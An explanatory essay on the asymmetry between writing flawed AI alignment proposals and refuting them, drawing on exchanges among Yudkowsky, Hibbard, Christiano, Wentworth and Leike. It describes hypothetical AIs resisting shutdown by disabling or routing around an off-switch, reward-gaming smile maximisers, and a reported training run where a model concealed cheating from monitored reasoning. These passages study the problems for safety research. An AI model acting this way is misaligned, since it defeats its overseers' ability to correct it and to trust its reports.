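# Why flawed AI alignment proposals are cheaper to make than to refute, and how senior researchers respond

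## What is the claim about proposing and refuting?

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend, including when the system is very capable. The problem arises because engineers train modern systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. During training, the system acts or answers, engineers score the result, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the engineers want, and a system may earn a high score in ways nobody intended. Training also covers only some of the situations the system will meet later, so behaviour that looked fine in the laboratory can fail in new situations. Researchers call this difference between training and later use distribution shift.

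In *Magical Categories* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, illustrates distribution shift with an old story that he does not vouch for. In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. The network sorted the researchers' photographs perfectly, including ones it had not been trained on, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

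In most branches of engineering, people can build a design, watch it fail and try again. Yudkowsky argues, in an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) last updated in 2025, that AI alignment has to work on the first try at a dangerous level of capability, because a failure there would kill the people who might have tried again. Anyone who accepts even a weaker version of this claim has to judge many plans by argument, before a full test is possible.

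An alignment proposal describes a method that its author expects to produce an aligned AI. A simple example is to train an AI to make people smile. This simplifies a more careful plan that Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison published in a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then wire the result into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewards the machine and unhappiness punishes it. Hibbard anticipated that a machine maximising average happiness might gain by letting unhappy people die, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

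Yudkowsky's answer of May 2003 survives because Hibbard (2003) quoted it in his reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Yudkowsky wrote that such a machine would be satisfied by a drug that induces euphoria, or by "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. The plan would seem to work while the machine was too weak to replace people with mannequins. This is a refutation, meaning a specific account of how a proposal fails. Anyone who offered Hibbard's plan today without addressing this objection would be making a naive proposal, one that fails for a reason specialists already know and its author has not addressed.

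### The argument in premises

Some people in the field regard exchanges of this sort as a bad bargain. Their argument has four premises:

1. Flawed alignment proposals are quick to write.
2. Showing how a proposal fails takes expertise, and much more time than writing it took.
3. Few people have that expertise.
4. The same people do alignment research, so the hours they spend on answers come out of their research.

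It follows that answering proposals one by one slows progress on alignment, and slows it more as proposals multiply.

Premise 2 is that flawed proposals take less time to make than to refute. It gets most of the attention, but a little arithmetic suggests that it matters less to the argument than it seems to. Suppose that N proposals arrive in a year, that each takes an expert r hours to refute, and that E experts share the work equally. Each expert then loses N × r / E hours. With invented figures of 1,000 proposals, eight hours apiece and 20 experts, each loses 400 hours, or ten working weeks. The time spent writing the proposals isn't in the formula and matters only indirectly, because N tends to be large when proposals are quick to write. A field could therefore be overwhelmed by a large number of proposals that take no longer to refute than to write, yet easily handle a few that take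 a hundred times longer to refute than to write.

The number of experts is hard to estimate. An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, cites 300 full-time technical safety researchers as a plausible estimate. That figure is out of date, and it counts everyone in technical safety work, surely a larger group than the people whose verdict on a new plan would carry weight.

The argument also depends on the unstated assumptions that a proposal needs an answer and that an answer to one proposal is no use against the next. The second assumption is doubtful. In the forum post *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that he considered these ideas whole research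 topics that people had mistaken for solutions, rather than bad ideas. Still, if Wentworth's guess is roughly right, one good reply could serve many people.

### Who has to be satisfied

The effort needed to refute a proposal depends on whom the refutation has to convince, and people who argue about whether refuting is harder than proposing often have different audiences in mind.

The critic is the easiest to satisfy. Yudkowsky (2022) writes in *AGI Ruin*, his best-known list of reasons for pessimism, that no existing plan survives his "instantly pointing at the giant visible gaping holes" in it. His reply to Hibbard fits that description, since it was no longer than Hibbard's own statement of the idea. If satisfying the critic is enough, premise 2 looks false. But a critic can be satisfied and still be wrong, and nobody else can tell.

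A refutation may still not satisfy the proposer. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, held that Yudkowsky's objection contradicted itself because it required a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) gave up the plan, admitting that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still called the argument about tiny smiling faces mistaken, and said it was now moot as well. The flaw he conceded closely resembles the euphoria drug in Yudkowsky's 2003 message, so half of that three-sentence objection may have been nearly right, by Hibbard's own standards, nine years before he gave up the plan. He credited other people's work with identifying the general problem.

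Even a published refutation can take a lot of work to understand for onlookers such as funders, students, and other researchers deciding what to work on. MIRI had published a reply to a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which aims for an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences instead of its own. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) that he struggled with that reply "for a really long time" before he could state its central point. Each reader in his position has to repeat that work.

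Onlookers also differ over how much proof they want. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, 21 years after Hibbard's column, another alignment researcher, Quintin Pope, wrote that nobody had yet given a clear, mechanistic reason why rewarding an AI for making you smile is bound to fail. He himself thought only that it was a terrible idea and would probably fail. Wentworth replied that in such a young field nobody will prove beyond doubt that an approach fails or that it works, and that judging an approach "unlikely" to work is enough when choosing what to work on. Showing that a plan is a poor bet takes far less work than showing that it is impossible, and Pope was asking for something close to the latter.

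### Where the argument comes from

The argument seems to have no standard statement. People piece it together from a remark about political television, a warning to amateur cryptographers, and several things Yudkowsky wrote over about twenty years.

The remark comes from Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer. According to the University of Sydney's *Bulldust assymetry factor in fake news* (2022), the idea came to him in 2013 as he watched a journalist spar with a former prime minister on a talk show. His principle is that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. He meant it as a quip and had not measured anything. Someone correcting a politician on television has to persuade the audience, so the principle is about convincing onlookers. It gives no reason to think that an expert reading an alignment proposal will need long to see the mistake.

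Cryptography supplies a closer parallel. "Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer" (Schneier, 1998, in *Crypto-Gram*) concludes that creating a cipher is easy but analyzing it is hard. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier was receiving about two new cipher designs a week from amateurs when he wrote it. He warned that anyone can create a cipher that they themselves cannot break, which is now known as Schneier's law. A designer's failure to find a flaw in their own work is therefore no evidence that the work is sound. Schneier added that the best cryptographers are too busy to break everything, so they choose what to look at.

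That line sounds like the claim that proposals take less work to make than to refute, but Schneier's examples involve two different kinds of work. Gaining confidence in a good cipher is slow, and his team spent more than 1,000 hours analysing their own design, Twofish. Breaking a bad cipher can be quick. He tells of an amateur who kept bringing a cryptographer the same cipher, altered slightly after each break. The cryptographer eventually laid three envelopes on the table, each holding a different attack, and told the man to read one and come back once he had found the other two himself. The amateur never returned. The cryptographer had lost patience with the repetition rather than with any single break, so the complaint is more about the number of proposals (N in the formula above) than the effort of refuting each one (r).

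Arbital's *Show me what you've broken*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on alignment, applies Schneier's law to alignment. It advises anyone who wants to demonstrate competence in the field to expose flaws in existing schemes before trying to solve the whole problem. A commenter doubted the parallel, saying that "we couldn't break it" is generally the best result available for ciphers, whereas in alignment "we can say much more". If that is right, critics can ask a proposer for positive reasons to believe in a plan, rather than relying only on their own search for flaws. The entry's defender replied that computer security as a whole, not only cipher design, begins with learning to break things, but the two did not resolve their disagreement.

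Among Yudkowsky's own writings, *Re: Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), an e-mail to Hibbard, comes closest to premise 2. In it he complained that a critic of an AI plan faces a number of "cheap" responses whenever the plan lacks mathematical detail. The proposer can always say that his own algorithm will not have the problem. Yudkowsky knew of just one AI design rigorous enough to rule out that response, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. The same e-mail lends some support to premise 1. Yudkowsky had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published his idea in a journal, while others had made similar arguments in conversation or in "emails composed in thirty minutes". So the asymmetry he described lay mainly in the later rounds of an exchange, where a proposer can give a vague defence in one sentence but a critic needs much more to rule it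 out.

*AGI Ruin* is the main source for premises 3 and 4. Yudkowsky complains that key people see it as their job to propose solutions and "somebody else's job to prove those solutions wrong". He writes that a world that was going to survive would not leave the finding of lethal problems to "one tired guy with health problems". He adds that funders cannot tell good work from bad unless he stands over them and evaluates everything, which he lacks the stamina to do. He is describing his own position, and several researchers replied at the time that they could have written much of the list themselves. The 2025 edition keeps the complaint about proposers but omits the remark about the tired guy. Yudkowsky does not say in either version that refuting a plan is slow. He objects that proposers leave the search for flaws to others, which implies that they should attack their own plans.

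The bluntest statements of the argument come from newcomers. In *Monthly Doom Argument Threads Doom Argument Wiki*, a post on the forum LessWrong, LVSN suggested collecting the strongest arguments that alignment will fail, because pasting them in would be "a lot easier" than explaining to each hopeful person why their solution does not work. LVSN began the post by warning that they might have no idea what the subject was about.

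Another forum post, *We Need a Consolidated List of Bad AI Alignment Solutions*, makes a similar request and offers its own one-paragraph proposal for an AI that treats humans as it would want a more powerful agent to treat it. One reader told the author to break the idea himself, and added that people with proposals should think for at least five minutes about why they might not work. The author found this a bit rude. The proposal did have a flaw: to follow the rule, the AI would have to know how a cleverer agent thinks, and knowing that would already make it as clever. The critic explained this in a few lines, and the refutation satisfied the proposer.

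## Why would refuting a flawed proposal take longer than writing it?

That last refutation stayed short because the author had proposed one definite rule and accepted the first good objection to it. Many proposals are less definite, so the critic has to refute several versions. Many proposers also answer an objection by amending the plan, and the critic has to start again. Each step takes longer when the proposer doesn't know a concept that the objection depends on, or when nobody can safely run an experiment to settle who is right.

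### Plans with more than one reading

Suppose someone proposes an AI that will help humanity and stay safe because people approve its plans before it acts. A critic warns that an AI much cleverer than its overseers could get a harmful plan past them. The proposer pictures a modest assistant whose plans anyone can check, and sees no danger. The critic then points out that a modest assistant will do nothing to stop a rival from building something worse, so the proposer pictures a far more capable machine. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but no single AI is both modest enough for anyone to check and capable enough to stop the rival.

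Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, has listed shifting assumptions about the AI's abilities among the common faults that Yudkowsky finds in alignment plans. A proposer needn't be evasive to make this mistake, because it is easy to imagine strong abilities when answering one objection and weak abilities when answering the next without noticing the change. Bensinger also lists the failure to decide whether the AI will carry out limited tasks and accept correction, or will work out for itself what is good for humanity and pursue that. The two designs run into different problems, and a proposer who hasn't chosen between them can believe the plan avoids all of those problems. These ambiguities multiply, so a plan that doesn't specify whether the AI is weak or strong, or whether its goal is limited or open-ended, could mean four different plans.

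Yudkowsky himself did this kind of work in 2018, when he wrote a long reply to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback. Christiano had proposed a method called capability amplification, which builds a capable AI out of weak ones. Engineers would start with an AI that imitates a person thinking about a question for, say, a day. They would have many copies work together to answer harder questions than any one copy could, then train a new AI to imitate the group and repeat the process with copies of the new AI. Christiano hoped that if the starting AI had no harmful goals and no step introduced any, the much more capable final AI would have none either.

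Yudkowsky's reply runs to several thousand words, in large part because he saw "a lot of free variables" in the plan and didn't know which version he was attacking. In conversation, Christiano had answered his objections in ways that Yudkowsky thought made other difficulties worse. So he took one variable, how closely the AI would imitate a person, and considered several settings. An exact imitation would share the person's good character, which he counted as a real advantage, but he thought that only a superhuman AI could produce one, so engineers would have a dangerous machine before the method could begin. If the AI imitated people of below-average intelligence who each worked for a single day, he doubted that any number of them would invent even the wheel. An imitation just good enough to fool a human judge could have harmful effects that no human judge would spot.

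Yudkowsky also considered how engineers might get honest imitations out of AIs they do not trust. He recalled Christiano's suggestion to train a million different predictors, compare their predictions and throw out the unfaithful ones. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that this might take 14 million test cases, each requiring a day of human thought, and a million times as much computation to run the system. Christiano agreed that a slowdown of that size would make the plan unworkable. But he had offered the idea as one of three options, thought there were ways to reduce the slowdown, and had since become pessimistic about the idea. He did not think exact imitation was plausible either, and was not relying on it. Yudkowsky had therefore spent much of his effort on versions of the plan that Christiano did not hold.

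Christiano recognised this, and thanked Yudkowsky for arguing against so many alternatives in order to give him the benefit of the doubt. He agreed that all the difficulties were legitimate, but kept the approach because he thought most of them would affect competing approaches too. Yudkowsky kept recommending that people fund Christiano.

Capability amplification was serious research, so the exchange about it is a poor guide to how long an amateur's plan takes to refute. An amateur usually leaves more unspecified, which gives a critic more interpretations to address. But the plan may fail for the same reason under every interpretation, and then one objection is enough.

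Critics can be vague too, which gives the proposer extra work. In his 2018 reply, Yudkowsky called a faithful imitation of human behaviour "a pretty huge ask". A later critic argued that language models had made this objection look much less convincing, and that anyone who calls a strategy doomed because it requires something too hard for a safe AI should name the task. A defender of Yudkowsky's view replied that an AI's good behaviour while it is harmless is little evidence of how it will behave once it is dangerous. To answer the objection before anyone names the task, a proposer has to show that it fails on every reading.

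### Patches that move the problem

A proposer who accepts an objection can patch the plan with a small change that blocks the objection but leaves the underlying flaw in place. Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a difficulty patch-resistant if most simple fixes only make it reappear somewhere else. A patch-resistant problem may still have a solution.

One of the entry's two examples is a shutdown button. An engineer writes a shutdown function into her AI's code. Once the AI can rewrite its own code, it deletes the function, because it will achieve more of its goal if it keeps running. The engineer then changes the AI's utility function, the formula for scoring outcomes that the AI tries to maximise. The AI now loses a million points for deleting or disabling the shutdown function, so it leaves that function alone and writes another that restarts the AI after a shutdown. When she also takes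 off a million points for operating after a shutdown, the AI builds a separate agent to pursue its goals while the AI itself is technically off.

The patches fail because none of them removes the AI's reason for staying on. Staying on helps with almost any goal, as does gaining resources, and researchers call such steps convergent instrumental strategies. When the engineer blocks one route, the AI takes the next best one, which tends to be very similar. This is usually called the nearest unblocked strategy.

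Suppose the AI chooses the plan x with the highest score U(x). A patch subtracts a penalty P(x), which is huge for the plans the engineer has thought of and zero for every other plan, so the AI now maximises U(x) − P(x). Because the patch leaves U unchanged, a plan just outside the penalised set, which closely resembles the AI's original choice, will often have nearly the same U(x) without any penalty.

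In Arbital's other example, as in the simplified version of Hibbard's plan, programmers build an AI to increase smiling, because smiles usually go with happiness. The AI proposes fixing people's lips in place with metal pins. When the programmers redefine the target as the brain states that have normally produced smiles, the AI proposes heroin. When they exclude artificial drugs, it proposes altering people's genes so that their bodies make large amounts of natural opiates. When they explain that people should live through events that naturally cause happiness, it proposes putting everyone in a simulated world.

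The problem in this chain comes from the complexity of human values and doesn't depend on the AI protecting itself. What people mean by a good life has many independent parts, and a programmer who gets one right may still get the others wrong. Smiles and pleasure accompany a good life in ordinary circumstances, but an AI that maximizes either one creates circumstances that are far from ordinary. Every simple definition fails in its own extreme case, which programmers tend to discover only after they have adopted the definition.

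In both chains, the answer to a patch is about as short as the patch, so patching lengthens the exchange even though no single step takes much work. Yudkowsky complained of this imbalance in 2006, when he wrote about "cheap" responses. The critic cannot try every future patch, and can only end the exchange with a general argument, either that the AI still gains by staying on or that no short definition will capture what people value. This works if the proposer accepts the argument.

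A proposer may have good grounds to doubt a critic's prediction that patches to an alignment plan will keep failing. In Arbital's own historical parallel, a problem that resisted patches was eventually solved. Early AI researchers tried to write logical rules for a burglar alarm. An alarm suggests a burglar, an earthquake can set off the alarm, and an alarm together with an earthquake suggests that there was no burglar. Their logic could not express this neatly, so they kept having to add special cases. Causal models, which represent burglars and earthquakes as separate causes of the alarm, later produced all the right inferences from one compact structure. The critic is betting that the proposer has not found a structure of that kind.

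The argument also applies only to some designs. The AI has to search for the plan that scores best, in a world too complicated for engineers to list every substitute for a banned plan. In noughts and crosses, an engineer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square does the same job. Christiano objected that an AI built to maximise a stated target, with penalties added, looks so clearly doomed that he did not expect anyone to build one. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano's preferred designs would also turn out to maximise something once somebody described them in detail. So a critic may have to argue about what sort of machine the proposer has in mind before using either chain.

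A machine might learn a general lesson from its patches, but the simplest lesson that fits the examples may be the wrong one. If people tell a cleaning robot not to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, it could infer that they don't want it to break any vases. Modern neural networks do often generalise well to examples outside their training data. But when people reward a machine by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits its experience at least as well as "do what they want".

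Something similar happened in the early 1980s, when Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame and exploited a rule that let damaged warships change places with ships held in reserve. The organisers changed the rule. According to Lenat, the new rules introduced more loopholes than they removed, including one that let a player keep a fleet agile by sinking its damaged ships.

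*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a recent case from Google's safety card for its model Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that did not feed into any production model, the training put pressure on the reasoning the model wrote out while solving problems. Mentions of cheating in that reasoning fell by 61%, while features of its solutions associated with cheating rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure, so the pressure probably caused the omissions. These cases support the claim that blocked behaviour tends to come back in another form, but nobody in either case measured how long a refutation takes.

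### Ideas the critic has to teach first

The shutdown example will persuade only someone who sees why a machine with an unrelated goal would avoid being turned off. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how well they knew this idea, called instrumental convergence, and others from AI safety. In the survey's table, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. The abstract gives the share who had heard of the term as only 21%, which is probably wrong, since 37% in the table knew at least a little about it.

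People can have the idea without knowing the term. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. A critic would have to explain more to the 35% who agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Other subjects have obscure vocabulary too, since 41% of respondents had little or no familiarity with Markov random fields, a topic from machine learning courses. These percentages are rough, because only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied.

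A critic can explain instrumental convergence in a paragraph, but some objections need more preparation, even between experts. Midway through his reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky had to stop and explain an idea he had not yet written up. He argued that it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Engineers can reward an AI for what they can check, so training does not rule out hidden extra behavior. Christiano answered that a more capable AI, with some view of the weaker one's internal workings, might detect such behavior. Once a critic has written up an idea like this, later refutations can link to it, which is part of the case for published lists of failure modes.

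Onlookers can be harder to teach than proposers. In Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), a medieval lord watches an enemy run water through a pile of dung and mix what comes out with coal and brimstone. An adviser warns him that the powder will explode. The lord has no reason to think an explosion more likely than any other result, and he would need to learn an enormous amount of chemistry to check the claim by reasoning. If a second adviser says the ritual lets the enemy see distant places, the lord could listen to the two debate indefinitely and still not know which to believe. Wentworth's advisers stand for AIs, but a funder listening to two alignment researchers may be in much the same position. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty in simple cases, since people can see what is wrong with pinning someone's lips into a smile without learning a new science.

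### When no experiment settles the matter

The lord could test the powder only by following an untrusted adviser's recipe for explosives in his own yard. A critic of an alignment plan often has the same problem, because some flaws would appear only in an AI capable enough to do serious damage. By contrast, a cryptographer who doubts a cipher can break it and show the result without putting anyone at risk.

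Tests that are safe to run may not show whether a proposal is flawed either. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make their programs fail silently, so the dashboard improves but customers are no better off. He thinks training an AI on human approval similarly rewards problems that people overlook. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works as promised, but never asks whether it could also be used to make a bomb. Leaded petrol ran well in engines, but its harm to people took decades to come to light. When a proposer has a successful demonstration, the critic has to explain why a flawed plan would have produced the same one.

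An argument of this kind can go on for a long time. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) considered an AI roughly equivalent to a thousand very clever people, already more or less under control, with researchers reading its reasoning and setting traps for it. He asked whether the researchers could improve it step by step until it was fully corrigible, meaning that it would reliably accept correction from the people in charge. Harms thought this would probably fail, and Wentworth was sure it would. Harms guessed the chances of surviving a sudden jump in capability (75%), deception by the AI (50%) and confusion about what corrigibility is (30%), and multiplied them to get about an 11% chance of success.

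In the discussion that followed, Wentworth objected that training can select for behaviour that looks corrigible but not directly for the thinking behind it. Harms compared the AI to a pupil learning algebra. Each test she passes is some evidence that she understands, especially if the questions get harder and the teacher leaves the room. Harms then gave a sceptic's answer himself, that tests of ability reveal little about motives and that a pupil who knows she is being watched can fake a motive. Wentworth replied that people who measure a convenient substitute for what they care about usually misunderstand how the two are related, and would do better to ignore the measurement. Harms suspected that even his long dialogue had missed the root of their disagreement. Nearly all this effort went into whether the proposal would certainly fail or only probably fail, which a funder doesn't need to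 settle.

Christiano accepts that alignment has to work the first time it really matters, but he thinks researchers can learn from experiments and failures before then, which makes the lack of a final test less damaging. In 2018 he suggested to Yudkowsky that they look for simple tasks on which they expected different results, and try them. Such experiments help critics more than proposers, because failing in the laboratory counts against a plan, but passing doesn't show that it will keep working. For example, anyone who wants to make a model honest by policing its written reasoning has to explain a definite result from Google's training run.

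### Adding up the hours

A small model puts these causes together. It is only illustrative, and the numbers in it are invented:

effort = readings × rounds of patching × hours per objection

A proposal that took an hour to write takes nine hours to refute if it has three readings, each reading goes through three rounds of objection, and each objection takes an hour. Missing background and the lack of a decisive test both make each objection take longer.

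| Situation | Readings | Rounds | Hours per objection | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague plan, persistent proposer | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| The same, with background to teach | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Proposer settles on one reading | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| One reading, and the proposer accepts the first objection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model is pessimistic because it assumes that no objection to one reading helps with the next and that the critic teaches the same background again each time. It also describes a refutation meant to satisfy the proposer. A critic who only wants to satisfy himself can ignore the patches and finish in three hours, or sooner if he finds one flaw common to every reading. With the 1,000 proposals and 20 experts in the earlier example, each expert would spend 450 hours a year at nine hours per proposal, or 50 hours at one hour per proposal. Because the factors multiply,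 an easy way to shrink any one of them saves a lot of time.

### "What do you want the system to do?"

Yudkowsky narrows the possible readings of a proposal by asking the proposer what the system is for. A forum write-up, which Yudkowsky reviewed and thought incomplete, paraphrases a conversation in which he asked some junior researchers this. They had begun by describing the mechanics, in which an AI that answers questions would help build a second AI that acts. When Yudkowsky asked what they wanted the system to do, they said it should avoid developing its own goals, then that it should share human values and not kill anyone, and finally that it might find out for itself what to do. Yudkowsky replied that they were now planning to give a superintelligent system complete freedom and hope for the best. He compared them to startup founders who love to talk about their database but cannot say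 who their customer is.

The question helps because a task determines roughly how capable the AI must be. If the AI only has to suggest repairs to software, a critic can set aside objections that apply only to something far more powerful. The proposer can no longer describe the AI as a harmless assistant if its job is to stop everyone on Earth from building a dangerous AI. One reader of the write-up answered that the system should give people information and leave almost all of the universe untouched, but also keep humanity from destroying itself, by banning nanotechnology if necessary. That answer saves a critic time, because a machine that can enforce a worldwide ban plainly does much more than provide information. In the model, a clear answer reduces the number of readings from three to one and the critic's time from nine hours to three.

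Specifying a task doesn't prevent patches. The engineer with the shutdown button knows exactly what she wants her AI to do when she presses it, but she still goes through three rounds of them. The critic also can't tell from the task how the engineers will train the AI. In 2018, Yudkowsky challenged Christiano with a specific task, asking how Christiano's small agents would ever invent a certain advanced method for training neural networks, and he still had to address exact and rough imitation separately. When asked for a task, some people merely restate the ambiguity, for instance by saying that the AI should do whatever it thinks its owner ought to want.

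The question also suits complete plans better than individual techniques. One reader imagined someone asking the inventor of a better way to store passwords whether the people who logged in would do good things. The inventor could only say that secure logins are generally useful, which seems adequate. Another reader objected that making an AI do good is more or less the point of alignment, whereas a login system isn't meant to make people do good. Bensinger defended the question more narrowly. He explained that MIRI's own theoretical work often had no particular use in view because it aimed to make researchers less confused, but the junior researchers had been describing how to build and align an actual AI. A critic who demands a finished use for every technique will reject some good research along with the bad plans.

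It works least well when the two sides disagree about what an aligned AI would need to do. Yudkowsky believes that the first people to have one must quickly use it for some drastic act that prevents everyone else from building a lethal one. Christiano thinks an aligned AI could do enough by speeding up useful work, including safety research, as much as other AIs speed up dangerous work. Christiano would therefore accept "help with research" as a full answer, while Yudkowsky would hardly count it as one. A critic who calls that answer a flaw in the plan would first have to show that governments and companies could not cope with the danger in the meantime, and expertise in AI gives no special advantage in arguing about that.

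## Is judging a proposal really harder than making one?

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, based a research strategy on what looks like the opposite claim. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), he suggested that people may not need to solve alignment on their own. They could build an AI about as good at alignment research as the best human experts, make it trustworthy enough for that one job, and use it to work out how to align more capable successors. One of his reasons was that he found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with a good one. If that holds generally, an AI can write a hundred or a million ideas and people can pick out the best.

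In many other fields, judging work is easier than producing it. A mathematician may discard many approaches before finding a proof that a colleague can check in one reading. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike noted that a smartphone is easier to choose than to build. He calls easier evaluation "a very general principle" in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, and told Rob Wiblin, an interviewer at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that it applies to alignment research too. He admits exceptions, such as encryption, where scrambling a message takes far less work than breaking the code. He was concerned with whether the work he wanted to automate was another exception.

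### How both claims can be true

Leike's claim that judging a proposal is easier than producing a good one is consistent with flawed proposals being easier to produce than to refute. Suppose that a flawed proposal takes an hour to write, a good one takes 2,000 hours, or about a working year, and either takes nine hours to judge. With these invented figures, judging a proposal takes nine times as long as writing a flawed one, but less than a hundredth as long as producing a good one.

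Even when judging one proposal takes less time than producing a good one, finding a good one among many flawed ones can take more. If a fraction p of proposals are good and each takes v hours to judge, a reader needs v / p hours on average to find a good one. If producing a good proposal directly takes g hours, searching is faster only when v / p is less than g, or p is greater than v / g. With the figures above, more than about one proposal in 222 has to be good. If one in 100 is good, the search takes about 900 hours on average. If only one in 1,000 is good, it takes about 9,000 hours, and the reader would do better to work on the problem directly.

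The nine hours apply when the judge has to persuade the proposer. A judge of AI-written ideas doesn't have to, and can throw away 999 of them without giving reasons. In a comment collected in *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*, Leike noted that it matters much more to accept no bad proposals than to catch every good one, because more computing power can always produce more proposals.

The judge also has to be right. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is good, and that a careful judge recognises every good one but also passes 1% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, he will pass the good one and about ten bad ones, so a plan he approves has only about a one in eleven chance of being good. Whether Leike's strategy works depends heavily on that error rate, and the discussion under his essay was largely about how low people can get it.

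### Good plans and persuasive ones

Wentworth objected that researchers who train an AI to write proposals that look promising to a reviewer will also be training it to fool the reviewer. He argued that judging proposals is then no easier than writing them. Christiano thought the difference in difficulty depended on the subject. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people recognise good work far more easily than they produce it, even without a formal statement of the problem. In some other subjects everything depends on complicated judgements, and recognising good work is only slightly easier than producing it. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle.

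Wentworth argued that checking is easy in some subjects because they have precise definitions that hold up under pressure, and that nobody has found such definitions for the central ideas in alignment. Christiano replied that recognising a good definition is easier than finding one. He accepted that recognising good work can be hard, but denied that it is as hard as doing it.

Christiano then asked whether someone trying to write a convincing alignment proposal would find it easier to trick readers than to write something good. He answered that it depends on how long the readers have. In a short evaluation, he thought it "obviously easier" to fool them. In a long one, with equally well-informed critics looking for holes, he thought that doing good work would soon become easier, although this too varies with the kind of work. His own exchange with Yudkowsky in 2018 was a long evaluation of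 this sort, and it did not lead them to agree.

Wentworth answered with a counting argument about all the possible ten-page documents that a reviewer would consider good alignment proposals. Requiring that these documents also be good adds another complicated condition, and each such condition exponentially reduces the number that remain. Documents that only look good must therefore vastly outnumber those that are also good.

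Another participant put illustrative numbers on this. Perhaps 2^200 of all 10,000-bit strings are proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 are proposals that would produce an aligned AI. A promising proposal picked at random then has a one in 2^100 chance of being correct. Longer scrutiny helps, but not enough on these numbers. Perhaps 2^300 proposals would pass a quick check during training, 2^250 would pass a day of scrutiny by Christiano, 2^200 a month and 2^150 five years. Even after five years, there would be 2^50 remaining proposals, about a million billion, for each correct one.

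Nobody picks documents at random. The participant who supplied the numbers thought that people who are trying to find the truth explore only a tiny part of this space, and that most of that part is correct. Christiano made a related objection to Wentworth's argument, saying it would apply just as well to human authors. It would then follow that nearly everything people write that looks like good alignment work is persuasive but bad, which he found "kind of true and kind of not true". He also distrusted an argument whose conclusion didn't depend on how clever the reader was.

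Wentworth thought that human authors have an advantage that the count leaves out. They can see how they reached an idea, so they can trust the process as well as the result. If they set out their reasoning, a careful reader gets some of the same benefit, because a whole train of thought is harder for people to fake than a conclusion. An AI may think so differently from people that faking readable reasoning is easier for it than following it. Wentworth and Christiano ended by agreeing on where they differed. Christiano thought it "obviously wrong" that evaluation stays as hard as generation until the evaluator is almost perfect, and Wentworth did not.

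The exchange is mildly reassuring about human plans. Another participant pointed out that a human proposal may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected it for looking secure while being insecure. An amateur who has never heard of an objection has done nothing to hide the flaw it identifies, so a specialist has a good chance of seeing that flaw at once. Someone else noted that Wentworth's worry applies to an AI rewarded for impressing reviewers, and much less to one that only imitates existing research.

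As a fallback, Leike argued that if judging alignment proposals turns out to be no easier than producing them, "we're in pretty big trouble" anyway, because researchers will struggle to convince others that any good human proposal is worth adopting. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote a well-known cryptography library, replied that people are instead too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and cited the history of philosophy and of cryptography. Teaching everyone to look harder for flaws would not solve this, because the counterarguments may have hidden flaws too, and somebody still has to decide when it's safe to stop looking and switch the AI on.

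One participant answered that people basically without question recognise good ciphers, and good attacks on ciphers, more easily than they generate them. Wei Dai replied with the example of AES, a standard cipher that experts widely consider secure. He guessed that designing it took perhaps 10% as much effort as learning what a good cipher looks like, including all the attacks it has to resist. Even now, nobody can prove that AES is secure. The two disagreed because DaiTcounted the work of discovering the attacks as part of judging a cipher, and the other participant did not. Once cryptographers know the attacks, they can test a new cipher against them fairly quickly. Alignment researchers are still discovering the ways a plan can fail, so a critic may have to work out a new kind of failure before using it against a plan.

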